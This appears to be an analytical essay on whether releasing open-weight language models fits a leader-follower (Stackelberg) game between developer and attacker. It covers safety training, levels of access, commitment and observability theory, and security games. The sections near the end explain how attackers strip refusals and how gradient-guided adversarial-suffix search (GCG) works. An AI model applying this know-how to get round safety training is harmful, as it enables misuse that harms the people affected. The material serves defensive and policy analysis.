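# White-box access to open-weight language models as full observation of safety training

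## Open-weight release and the leader-follower game

An open-weight language model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and modify. Well-known examples are Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Before releasing such a model, a developer normally gives it safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests and resist manipulation. Anyone who downloads the weights then has white-box access, meaning they can run the model and inspect every step of its computation, including the steps that lead to a refusal.

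In a leader-follower game, one side commits to a choice and the other sees it before responding. It is also called a Stackelberg game, after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described it in 1934 for firms competing on quantity. Open release appears to fit this game closely. The developer leads by publishing a safety-trained model, and an attacker who can inspect every number in it follows. If the comparison holds, a developer could solve the game to find which model to publish. The comparison depends on several assumptions, each of which can fail separately.

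### What a release contains

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Let θ stand for the weights, x for a request and y for a response of n tokens. The probability of the whole response is then a product:

p_θ(y | x) = p_θ(y₁ | x) · p_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p_θ(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Someone who has θ and knows the architecture (how the numbers combine) can compute this product for any request and any response, even one the model would almost never give. The calculation also produces the model's activations, the vectors of internal values at each layer and token. The same person can compute gradients, which measure how the probability would change if a weight or part of the input changed slightly.

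*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) is a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. It points out that most models labelled "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers publish neither the training pipeline nor the datasets. It also stresses that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw them afterwards.

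*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own computers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. OpenAI cannot reverse a release of gpt-oss-120b in this way. That model had more than 3 million downloads a month when the paper appeared, and existing copies would keep working even if OpenAI stopped distributing it.

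A developer who hosts a model can also filter requests and answers, check who the users are, and monitor for abuse. Someone who runs the weights themselves can leave out these safeguards. Tse and colleagues conclude that after release "safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply."

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of release decisions, treats release as a spectrum. Staged access is the most restrictive option, followed by hosted services, then weights that anyone can download, and finally systems that are open in full. Z.AI moved along this spectrum with GLM-5.3, releasing it first to vetted security partners, then to a wider public through an interface, and finally as full weights. An ordinary open-weight release shields no parameters, but *Gradient Immunity* (2026) studies a partly protected release, in which the provider leaves most parameters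 open to retraining and shields a small safety-critical subset, for example by freezing or encrypting it. Its threat model excludes attackers who delete or replace the shielded part.

### How safety training produces refusals

A pretrained language model has learned to continue text, and it will continue a harmful request much as it continues anything else. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes two complementary ways developers then train the model to refuse. In one, people collect harmful requests on chosen topics, and developers fine-tune the model to refuse them. In the other, an automated method, often a second language model, searches for prompts that get past the refusals, and developers train the model on those prompts.

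The simplest kind of fine-tuning shows the model a harmful request x together with a refusal y and adjusts θ so that p_θ(y | x) rises. Preference training uses two responses to the same request, a better one y_w and a worse one y_l. A common version, direct preference optimisation, minimises the loss

−log σ( β · log [ p_θ(y_w | x) · p_ref(y_l | x) / ( p_ref(y_w | x) · p_θ(y_l | x) ) ] )

Here p_ref is a reference model, typically the model before this stage, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the new model close to the reference model. The loss falls as the new model raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, compared with the reference model. If the better response is a refusal, training makes the model refuse more.

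A model that refused everything would score perfectly on refusals, so developers have to train against that as well. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, a study of defences against malicious retraining, write the objective as a sum of two losses:

L_align(θ) = L_s(θ) + L_c(θ)

The first term falls when the model refuses harmful prompts, and the second falls when it answers harmless ones correctly. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) makes this balance explicit by giving the model a bonus for refusing an unsafe request or answering a safe one, and an equal penalty for answering an unsafe request or refusing a safe one.

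Safety training raises the probability that a model will refuse certain kinds of request. The refusals come from the same parameters as the model's grammar and its knowledge of chemistry, not from a separate blocking mechanism. An attacker can therefore try to make a harmful answer more probable again by rewording the request, changing the activations, or training the model further.

### Degrees of access, operators and outsiders

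An attacker's options depend on his access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes levels of access to AI systems using the usual terms from software testing. With black-box access, a person can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities or a selection of activations. White-box access covers the weights, activations and gradients, and allows fine-tuning. The paper also describes a fourth category, outside-the-box access, which covers training data, methods, documentation and internal test results. Downloading an open-weight model gives an attacker full white-box access, but only the outside-the-box information that the developer chooses to publish.

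Some definitions of white-box access require more than the weights. In the taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, a white-box attacker also knows the training data, and one who knows the parameters but not the data is gray-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), the training data and the pipeline that produced the model as part of white-box access. By either standard, someone who has downloaded an open-weight model has less than white-box access. Defining white-box access as possession of the weights fits open release better, but someone with that access can see the whole model without seeing everything the developer did.

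Two people who download the same weights can also differ greatly in what they can see and control. An operator runs the model himself, so he chooses its instructions, can read its activations as it works, and can edit or retrain it when it refuses. An outsider attacks someone else's deployment, such as a company's customer-service assistant built on an open-weight model behind the company's own instructions and filters. He can study his own copy for as long as he likes and try what he learns on the target, but he sees only what the service returns, and the company may have retrained its copy.

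An operator does not need to be skilled. Tse and colleagues sort potential attackers into four tiers by their means: ordinary users who rely on published tricks, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. They add that attackers in different tiers help one another. A professional team can strip the safeguards and publish a model that no longer refuses, which an ordinary user can then run.

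### The leader-follower game

Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses a two-by-two game to explain the value of commitment. The leader picks a row, U or D, and the follower picks a column, L or R. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose first that they choose at the same time. U gives her a higher payoff than D in either column (1 against 0, and 3 against 2), so she plays U. He can work this out, so he plays L, which gives him 1 against U, while R gives him 0. Each ends up with a payoff of 1.

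Now suppose she commits to a row before he moves, and he sees her choice. If she commits to U, he still answers L, and she gets 1. If she commits to D, he chooses R because it gives him 1 and L gives him 0, and she gets 2. Committing to D doubles her payoff, even though D is worse for her than U in both columns, because it changes his reply.

Conitzer names two requirements. The commitment must be absolute, and the follower must see it before he moves. Announcing D is not enough: once he had played R she would want to switch to U and collect 3, and since he can foresee this he would play L. Conitzer suspects that most game theorists would regard the version with commitment as a different game, with a different order of moves and different information, rather than as a new way of solving the old one. (A leader who can commit to a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over the rows, does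 better still.)

The example favors the leader in one respect, since she gains because the follower's own interest leads him to choose the column she prefers. A defender can't gain this way against an attacker who wants exactly what she fears, and a developer who publishes weights is committed whether or not it helps her.

### Release written as a game

Let the defender be the developer. She picks weights θ from the set Θ of models she could train, and the attacker picks an attack a from a set A. With U_D and U_A for their payoffs, the leader-follower solution is

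θ* = argmax over θ in Θ of U_D(θ, a*(θ)), where a*(θ) = argmax over a in A of U_A(θ, a)

The defender starts with the second expression. For each model she might publish, she works out the attacker's best response a*(θ), the attack that would serve him best. She then publishes the model that gives her the highest payoff against its own a*(θ). Her payoff has to include the model's usefulness to other users as well as the harm it enables, since otherwise she would publish a model that refuses everything. She controls θ only indirectly, by choosing the data and training method that produce the weights.

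The game needs a rule for ties, because two attacks may suit the attacker equally well while one does more damage. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026), on defending computer networks, distinguishes a favourable convention, under which the attacker picks the reply that is best for the defender, from a pessimistic one, under which he picks the worst. The pessimistic convention seems prudent for a developer who cannot take her move back.

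Consider an example with invented numbers. A developer has two candidate models that are equally useful for ordinary work. An attacker can either search for prompts that get past the model's refusals or retrain the model. The entries give the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the harmful behaviour. The attacker wants this rate to be high, and the developer wants it to be low.

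| | Prompt search | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 60% | 70% |
| **Model B** | 10% | 90% |

A developer who foresees both prompting and retraining expects attackers to retrain whichever model she publishes. She publishes A because retraining succeeds 70% of the time against A and 90% against B. A developer who thinks only of prompts publishes B, because prompts succeed 10% of the time against B and 60% against A. An attacker who retrains B then succeeds 90% of the time. But if attackers lack the hardware for retraining, B is the better choice, and publishing A, the game's solution, raises their success rate from 10% to 60%.

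### Five conditions

The claim that open release is a leader-follower game comes apart into five conditions:

1. Commitment: the defender fixes the weights first and cannot withdraw them.
2. Observation: the attacker sees what she chose.
3. Best response: he finds the attack that serves him best.
4. Options: the attacks open to him are the ones the model lists.
5. Anticipation: the defender knows his options and his aims, and trains accordingly.

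Zloczower and colleagues come close to stating the claim in these terms. In their account, the defender commits to a fixed defence before release, and the attacker observes the released weights and then chooses how long to train. An operator has many more options than training time.

Commitment looks the most secure of the five, because nobody can recall a download. It is also stricter here than in some related models. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026), the defender also leads, but she commits to a level of spending on finding and repairing weaknesses, and the defences themselves keep improving. The results depend on repairs reaching the system under attack. The publisher of an open-weight model can issue a repaired version but cannot make an attacker install it.

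The standard models place a strong requirement on what the attacker observes. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026), for example, the attacker knows with certainty which points of a network the defender has protected and plans a route around them. An operator has nearly this much knowledge of the weights. An outsider does not, because the deployment they attack may contain things that the download lacks.

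The best-response condition is hard to satisfy because it requires the best attack (the "argmax") from a set that includes every text a person could type. Operators can use the weights to guide suffix search, an automated search for text that makes a model comply when added to a request. They can also use them to find and remove internal directions associated with refusal. Neither method guarantees that no better attack exists.

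Casper, O'Brien and colleagues list ways of weakening a model's safeguards besides prompting and retraining, including pruning (deleting parts of the network), merging its weights with those of another model, and quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision). Most research on tamper resistance, the ability of safeguards to survive such changes, has tested only retraining. A game whose option set A contains only prompts, or only retraining, may describe a real contest between some attackers and some defenders, but it omits other options available to an operator.

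Of the game's conditions, anticipation has the least support in current practice. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded open-weight model families from 2025, one per organisation. Six mentioned safety-related curation of training data. None mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what an attacker could gain by tampering with the model. They warn that a developer may do more than it reports. Still, a leader who had solved the game would have had to consider these attacks, and nine of the ten reports contain no evidence that the developer did.

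### Three meanings of an exact description

Whether the game describes release "exactly" depends on what one asks of a description.

The leader-follower model may only need to describe correctly who moves when and what each side knows at that point. This requires the leader to commit to a move and the follower to observe it, but neither side has to play well.

Predicting which model a developer will publish and how much harm will follow requires all five conditions, along with payoffs that match what the developer and the attacker want. In the invented case above, the game predicts model A and a success rate of 70%. That prediction is wrong if the developer overlooks retraining or the attacker cannot afford it, even though the game still has the order of moves and the information right.

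The remaining use is to bound the worst-case harm. For any published θ, the harm from any attack in A is at most the largest harm that an attack in A can cause. This holds even if the attacker sees little, searches badly or wants something else, and whether or not the defender chose θ wisely. The bound can fail if A omits an attack. For example, 70% is not a valid bound for model A if somebody finds a way to combine prompt search with retraining and succeeds against it 80% of the time.

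*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reasons in the same way about a related decision, in which the leader is an AI laboratory that chooses when software defenders and their adversaries each get a new model. The paper assumes a zero-sum contest with an adversary who only wants to do damage. A real adversary would also weigh the costs of attacking and attack less, so within the model this assumption gives an upper limit on harm. NIST similarly says that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions and are mainly useful for testing a system against worst-case adversaries.

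Such a bound is harder to establish for an actual model. Tse and colleagues write that ordinary tests of inputs and outputs give only a lower bound on worst-case behaviour, and that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds." The second claim seems too strong. Tampering experiments bring researchers closer to the worst case, but any finite set of trials shows only that harm can reach a certain level, and an untried attack may cause more.

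### What players observe in published jailbreak games

Researchers have modelled jailbreaking, the use of prompts to get past a language model's refusals, as a game. These game models share much of their vocabulary with the claim about open release, but they make different assumptions about what each player can observe.

Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, treat a conversation as a series of leader-follower rounds. The attacker opens with a query. In each round, the defender commits to a response, which may accept, reject or redirect the request, and the attacker reads it before writing the next prompt. A jailbreak gives the attacker a payoff of 1 and the defender a payoff of -1, and any other ending gives both 0. A move that is safe in one round can hurt the defender in a later one. For instance, a polite redirection may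 give the attacker material for a follow-up that succeeds, where a flat refusal would have ended the attack.

Han and Zhu call this a game of perfect information, but the information is the history of the conversation. The attacker never looks inside the model and uses it only as a black box that labels each attempt. Since nobody can work through every possible conversation, Han and Zhu replace the full equilibrium with a local one. They test whether the average success of variations close to the current prompt exceeds what the attacker has already achieved by more than a small margin. If it doesn't, the defender has evidence about prompts near that one but little about distant ones. This game describes a hosted chatbot quite well, but it leaves out most of what the operator of an open-weight model can do.

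Wen and colleagues reverse the order, so that the attacker chooses a prompt first and the defender sees it before choosing a response. They prove that if a safe fallback such as a refusal exists for every prompt, a defender who replies optimally to each prompt always responds safely. This result requires that the defender be free to choose the best reply to each prompt. In an open release the response also comes after the prompt, but the developer already determined how the model would respond, apart from random sampling, when she fixed θ. An operator may have changed that behavior since.

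Paulus and colleagues use a game with no leader. They train an attacker model and a defender model together, each adapting to the other, and aim for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone. They also make the game non-zero-sum, because an attacker rewarded for any failure by the defender could win by making it produce gibberish, which is neither a useful answer nor a good refusal. Instead, they reward the attacker for getting the defender to comply with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. The defender trains against a simulated opponent inside the developer's training run, and it stops adapting when the developer publishes the weights.

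Their point about gibberish also applies to real attackers, most of whom presumably want a working model that does as they ask. Predicting what these attackers will do requires accounting for their own payoffs. A worst-case bound can ignore those payoffs, but it then includes damage that few attackers have any reason to cause.

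## Moving first and being observed as separate assumptions

The published jailbreak games differ over who moves first and what the second player sees. Most leader-follower models assume that one player moves first and that the follower observes that move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, separated these assumptions and asked whether moving first still helps when the follower sees the leader's choice imperfectly. He concluded that even slight noise removes the advantage. If he is right, a developer could be completely committed to her weights and still gain nothing by moving first, so commitment and observation need separate tests.

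### What release commits a developer to

In the two-by-two game above, the leader gains from committing to D only because she can't switch to U once the follower has answered. Publishing weights prevents such a switch, even without a contract or a reputation to protect, because the developer can't force anyone to use a repaired version. A company that hosts its model can change it for everybody, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

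Some copies get repaired. A firm that has built a customer-service assistant on the model has its own reasons to install a better version, and presumably many such firms would. An outsider attacking that assistant therefore faces a defender who can still respond, while an operator attacking his own copy does not. Releasing the weights thus commits the developer to the released version fully against operators but only loosely against outsiders.

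Developers also publish successor models, which makes release look like a game they play again every few months with the lessons of the last round. But a new model doesn't replace the old ones. If a developer has published θ₁, …, θₙ, an operator can attack whichever suits him, and his best payoff is

Vₙ = max over i ≤ n of [ max over a in A of U_A(θᵢ, a) ]

Another release can raise Vₙ or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. If last year's model already gives an attacker what he needs, stronger refusals in this year's model make no difference to him. They matter only for tasks the new model can do and the old one can't.

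Attackers do some of their work before the release. If they have a fixed list of prompts that worked on earlier models, they have already moved, and the developer is the follower because she can train against every prompt on the list. A program that computes an attack from a model's weights is harder to classify as a first or second move. It fixes a rule a(θ) for replying to any model, but the resulting attack still depends on the weights the developer publishes. She can look for weights on which the program does badly, but after the release the attacker can improve the program and she can no longer respond.

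### Who leads when both sides keep updating

How fast each side adapts can matter more than who moved first. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies organisations that use a model to judge people who then adapt to it, such as loan applicants who open credit cards to raise their credit scores. Earlier work treated the organisation as the leader and assumed that people respond at once. The paper lets both sides learn over time, at different speeds.

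Their running example is a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for many months, spammers do best to write messages that get past it as it is. If the company instead retrains the filter every couple of hours and spammers change their messages once a week, then for most of the week a new message meets a filter that has already adapted to it. This makes the spammers the leaders. If μ is their choice and R is their loss, they should now minimise R(μ, θ_R(μ)), where θ_R(μ) is the filter the company will train in response, rather than R(μ, θ) for the filter θ they see today.

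The slower side generally leads, because the faster side has time to settle on its best response between the slower side's moves. The proof requires that the speeds differ enough and that both sides learn in particular ways. Leading isn't always an advantage. Zrnic and colleagues find that in logistic regression, a common statistical model, the organisation and the people it judges both prefer the outcome in which the people lead.

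The owner of a downloaded copy can refuse updates, so the developer can't count on responding to what an operator does and therefore moves first. The provider of a hosted model may be the faster side. If it can block a new attack within days and attackers need weeks to find another, attackers have to plan for the repair, perhaps by keeping a good attack quiet. A staged release such as that of GLM-5.3 moves from the hosted situation to the downloaded one. While outsiders could reach the model only through an interface, Z.AI could change it in response to what they found. After publishing the weights, it could no longer impose such changes on downloaded copies.

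### Bagwell's argument, step by step

Commitment therefore holds for the copies in operators' hands. The second assumption is that the follower observes the leader's choice. To relax it, we can keep the same two-by-two game but have the follower see that choice through an unreliable signal. The signal is right with probability 1 − ε (d after D, u after U) and wrong with probability ε. Bagwell's own example is the same game with different payoffs. In the version given in Turocy (2016), *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, the leader's payoffs are all 3 higher than here, and the follower's best responses are the same.

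Consider pure strategies first, so that the leader picks one row for certain.

1. Suppose there is an equilibrium in which she plays D. In equilibrium each player correctly anticipates the other's strategy, so the follower is sure of D before he sees any signal.
2. If he then sees u, either she has deviated or the signal is wrong. He gives a deviation no probability at all, and he knows that errors happen, so he puts u down to error. He plays R whatever he sees.
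3. Since he plays R whatever he sees, she gets 2 from D and 3 from U. She switches to U, and the supposed equilibrium collapses.
4. Suppose instead that she plays U. He again ignores the signal, and plays L. She gets 1 from U and would get 0 from D, so she stays.

The only pure equilibrium is U and L, the outcome of the simultaneous-move game. The argument holds however small ε is, even at one error in a billion. Step 2 fails only when ε is exactly zero. The follower must then believe an observation of u and answer it with L, so the leader does better to stick with D. Looking again doesn't help much, because it reduces the error without eliminating it. With five independent looks, each with a 10% chance of error, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time.

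### The reply, and a laboratory test

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied to Bagwell in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, tracing his result to the restriction to pure strategies. If the leader sometimes plays U on purpose, a u signal gives the follower some information about the leader's move, so the follower has a reason to pay attention to it.

Let her play D with probability 1 − ε. When the follower sees d, he is almost sure of D and plays R. When he sees u, she may have played D and the signal may be wrong, which has probability (1 − ε)ε, or she may have played U and the signal may be right, which has probability ε(1 − ε). These are equal, so he is indifferent between his columns and can play R with some probability r. She is willing to mix only if her two rows pay the same. D pays 2[(1 − ε) + εr] and U pays 1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)r], and setting them equal gives

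r = (1 − 4ε) / (2 − 4ε)

With 1% noise she gets 1.99 on average, almost the full value of commitment. The formula gives a negative r once ε exceeds a quarter, and Turocy accordingly finds that this equilibrium needs a signal that is right at least three-quarters of the time (or wrong that often, which would serve as well). There is also a third equilibrium, close to the simultaneous-move outcome. With 1% noise the three look like this:

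| Equilibrium | Leader plays D | Follower plays R after d | Follower plays R after u | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | never | never | never | 1 |
| Mixed, low commitment | 1% | 51% | never | 1.01 |
| Mixed, high commitment | 99% | always | 49% | 1.99 |

Theory alone doesn't settle which of these equilibria players would reach. Van Damme and Hurkens constructed a selection method that picks the high-commitment one, but other methods are possible. For games with more leaders and followers, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, 1996) showed that, except in games with special payoffs, the game with slightly noisy observation has equilibria close to at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation.

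Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the question in an experiment with students in Berlin. The payoffs, in German marks, gave leader and follower the same incentives as the two-by-two game. Twenty leaders and twenty followers played each version for five rounds, never meeting the same partner twice. In the two versions with noise, a student drew one of 100 numbered chips to decide whether the follower got a true report. One chip produced a false report in the first of these versions, and ten did in the second.

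Leaders learned to commit more often, whereas they would have learned to give up on commitment if Bagwell's pure equilibrium described their play. With 1% noise, 13 of the 20 leaders chose the committing action in the first round and 19 did in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14, and in an additional session of ten rounds it rose from 3 of 11 leaders to 9. Followers mostly believed the signal. They saw the signal for the committing action 212 times, and only 16 times did they ignore it and reply as the pure equilibrium requires.

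Inexperienced players in the 10% version started near Bagwell's prediction, and Huck and Müller thought that richer games might end between the two outcomes. Still, an attacker who tests a model and believes the result behaves much like these students.

### When looking costs something

Someone who has the weights sees them without noise, but analysing them takes time, skill and hardware. A small cost of observation can weaken commitment as much as noise does. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, if the follower has to pay even a little to see the leader's choice, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if he couldn't see it. The logic resembles Bagwell's. A follower who can predict the leader's choice has no reason to pay to see it, and once he stops looking, she has no reason to stick to it. Morgan and Várdy also find that commitment regains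 its value if players are less than fully rational.

In the two-by-two game, mixing restores the value of commitment here too. Let the cost of looking be c, less than one half, and let the leader play D with probability 1 − c. A follower who looks always picks the correct column and gets 1 − c after the cost. One who plays R without looking is correct with probability 1 − c, so he expects the same payoff. The follower is therefore willing to look half the time. If he does, D gives the leader 2, and U gives her 1 when he looks and 3 when he doesn't, which also averages 2. She gets everything that commitment could give her, even though he looks only half the time.

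That equilibrium isn't available in every game. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, consider players who choose how much effort to spend on winning a prize. The leader always has a single best level of effort, so she can't randomize between levels in equilibrium, and any cost to the follower of observing her effort destroys the value of her commitment. They then let the follower pay to see the result of that effort instead, such as the distance a long jumper has jumped. Luck also affects the result, so he learns something by looking even if he has worked out the effort exactly. If the cost of looking is low enough, commitment keeps its full value.

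Weights are a result in this sense. Even an attacker who knew the developer's training recipe in detail could not work out billions of parameters without repeating the whole training run with the same data and the same random numbers. Both arguments against commitment assume that the attacker can predict the developer's choice without observing it, and that assumption isn't credible for a language model.

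A small change to Bagwell's game shows how much depends on that premise. Suppose the leader aims for D but produces U by accident with probability δ. A follower who sees u compares the probability of a real accident, δ(1 − ε), with that of a false report, (1 − δ)ε, and believes the signal whenever δ is larger than ε. If accidents happen 5% of the time and signal errors 1%, about 84% of u signals are genuine. The follower therefore answers u with L, and the leader does best to aim for D, with no deliberate mixing. Safety training is at least this unreliable, since a developer who aims for a model that refuses certain requests normally gets one that refuses most of them.

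Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the value of information shapes the value of commitment*, make the same point in general terms. The results against commitment require a follower who is completely certain what the leader has done, and they doubt that such followers exist outside the models. They also analyse a follower who sees the leader's choice exactly with probability p and otherwise sees nothing. In the two-by-two game, a leader who switches from D to U then gets p · 1 + (1 − p) · 3, or 3 − 2p, on average. This is no better than 2 if the follower sees the leader's choice at least half the time, so commitment then survives in pure strategies. In their own example, which has different payoffs, the threshold is three-quarters.

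This all-or-nothing version resembles open release more closely than Bagwell's does, because everyone who examines the weights sees the same numbers and some attackers never examine them. It is too coarse, however, because attackers can analyse the weights in more or less depth. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) lets the follower pay for a more or less precise signal and finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

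### When it matters little whether the attacker looks

A defender doesn't need to know whether anyone is watching if her best choice is the same either way. By the minimax theorem, this is true in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, as long as she can randomise. Airport police and air marshals face contests that aren't zero-sum, and they have used leader-follower models to plan checkpoints and patrols without knowing how closely attackers watch them. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) worked out when this uncertainty is harmless in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*.

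In a security game, the defender spreads a few guards over a list of targets, covering each with some probability, and the attacker picks one target. Covering the attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. If a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group, then every strategy that is optimal for a leader is also a Nash strategy. A defender who plans for an attacker who watches therefore also plays well against one who doesn't.

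The proof starts from the plans that make the attacker's best target as unattractive as possible, which are exactly the defender's Nash strategies. Suppose the defender moves first and her optimal plan is not one of these, so it leaves the attacker better off. She could switch to one of these plans, then reduce the cover on the targets he had liked best just until he liked them best again. Those targets would still have more cover than under the original plan, so she would be better off, and the original plan can't have been optimal. Reducing the cover is the step that requires guards who can cover part of a group of targets.

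Suppose the defender lacks that freedom and has one guard, who covers either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together. She would much rather see an attack on target 1 than on target 2, but covering that pair too often makes the attacker switch from 1 to 2. If she commits first and the attacker sees her plan, she covers the pair half the time, he attacks target 1, and she gets 9.5. If he can't see her plan, covering the pair less often doesn't influence him, so she covers it all the time. He attacks target 2, and she gets −2.

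The equivalence can also fail when the attacker can hit several targets at once. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with three targets, one guard and two simultaneous attacks. The defender loses 11 if target 1 is attacked while uncovered and 10 if it is attacked while covered, so a guard there barely reduces the damage from an attack. If the attacker can observe her strategy, guarding target 1 is still worthwhile because it leads him to attack elsewhere. Her optimal strategy as leader covers target 1 two-thirds of the time, and she loses 5 on average. In the simultaneous-move game she can't deter him, so she leaves target 1 uncovered, he attacks it, and she loses 12.5. Across thousands of randomly generated games with a single attack, the leader's strategy failed to be a Nash strategy less than 6% of the time in every setting. It failed far more often with two or three attacks.

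Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, ask how much a defender loses by preparing for a perfectly informed attacker when the real one has seen only k days of patrols, say. They restrict themselves to zero-sum security games and measure payoffs on a scale from −1 to 1. With m guards who can each cover at most d targets, the loss is at most of the order of

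√( ln(mdk) / k )

The bound doesn't depend on the number of targets. With ten guards covering one target each, its explicit form in the proof is about 0.53 after 100 observations and 0.07 after 10,000. The defender loses only the chance to exploit the attacker's ignorance, because an attacker who has seen less never leaves her worse off than the fully informed attacker she prepared for.

The bound has limits that matter for language models. Blum and colleagues prove that if the guards can cover enough targets relative to k, the loss can approach half a point on that scale. Safety training changes a model's answers to a huge number of prompts at once, so this case is hard to rule out. Blum and colleagues also give a game that isn't zero-sum in which the loss stays near half a point even when k is large.

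In a model release, as in a leader-follower security game, the defender (here the developer) moves first, and the attacker (the operator) needs to know what she has done but not what she wants. Most of the security game's other assumptions fail. An operator can try as many attacks as he likes, and one success may be enough. He can also retrain the model, which amounts to removing the guards. The developer cares about her ordinary users as well as about attacks, whereas the payoffs in a security game depend only on which target is attacked and whether she covered it. Training a model to refuse one kind of request often changes how it handles others, so she may not be able to reduce protection in one place without affecting the rest. An attacker who watches patrols learns the probabilities but not where today's guards will be, whereas an operator with the weights sees the developer's actual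 choice.

A developer therefore can't rely on the theorem of Korzhyk and colleagues to conclude that the best model to release is the same whether or not attackers study the weights. The one-sided guarantee in Blum and colleagues' work does apply to release, as the worst-case bound on harm described earlier. A developer who chooses a model for that bound may give up some usefulness or some protection against less skilled attackers.

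### Exact copies and sampled outputs

Weights pass from developer to attacker without noise. A download either matches the published file bit for bit or fails a routine check, so an attacker can't dismiss what he sees as a faulty signal, and Bagwell's argument doesn't apply. Analyzing the weights takes effort, but that threatens commitment only if attackers can predict the weights well enough to skip the analysis, and they can't. Because of the effort, some attackers will look closely, some will look a little, and others will just type prompts. A developer who hopes to steer attackers away from the worst misuse therefore has to consider how many of them will notice what she has done. The share of one half in the two-by-two game comes from its payoffs, and nobody has estimated the corresponding figure for a real release. A few analysts may be enough, since attackers share what they find.

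An outsider sees much less of a hosted model than of an open-weight one. They see only its answers, which are usually sampled at random from the model's probabilities, and a filter may have altered or blocked some of them. More queries would reduce this noise if the model stayed the same, but the provider can change it at any time, which makes earlier answers out of date. Because observation and commitment are both weak, a simultaneous-move game often fits better. If the provider makes repairs quickly, a game in which the attacker leads often fits better too.

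## Gradient-based search for adversarial suffixes

An operator can observe the developer's safety training exactly, but still has to work out how to respond to it. One option is to search for an adversarial suffix, which leaves the weights unchanged. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) introduced a method for this called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). The suffixes GCG finds mostly read as gibberish. Researchers have since built dozens of methods on it.

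### The objective

Let x be a request, s a suffix, and y* the opening that the attacker wants the reply to have. GCG looks for the suffix that minimises

L(s) = −log p_θ(y* | x, s)

This loss is the negative natural logarithm of the response probability from the first section, computed with the suffix added to the request. A loss of 0 means the model is certain to begin its reply with y*, and a loss of 2.0 means it does so about 14% of the time.

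Zou and colleagues target the opening of the model's response because a harmful answer can take many forms, and a search for one exact wording would miss the others. An opening that agrees to help can also work for almost any request. They chose openings that restate the request because a suffix could make a bare "yes" more likely by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke.

Researchers using this search expected that a model that had begun to comply would continue. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that models of that period often did so because safety training had mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply, and the models had little ability to correct course after those tokens.

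### Estimating the effect of a substitution

An attacker trying to fool an image classifier can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether that helps, but a token can only be replaced with another token. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) considers a suffix of 25 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of about 100,000, which allows 10¹²⁵ suffixes. There are 2.5 million ways to change just one token, and testing each one requires running the model again.

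GCG narrows these down with a technique from *HotFlip* (2017), which swapped characters to fool text classifiers. A language model first looks up each token's embedding, the vector that represents it, in a table. A lookup isn't differentiable, but as Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) explain in *ADAPT*, it gives the same result as multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. The gradient of this multiplication shows how the loss would change if the input moved slightly from the current token towards another, although no actual text corresponds to such a mixture.

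Let sⱼ be the token now at position j, e_v the one-hot vector of a possible replacement v, and gⱼ the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at that position. The estimated effect of the substitution is

estimated change in L = gⱼ · (e_v − e_sⱼ)

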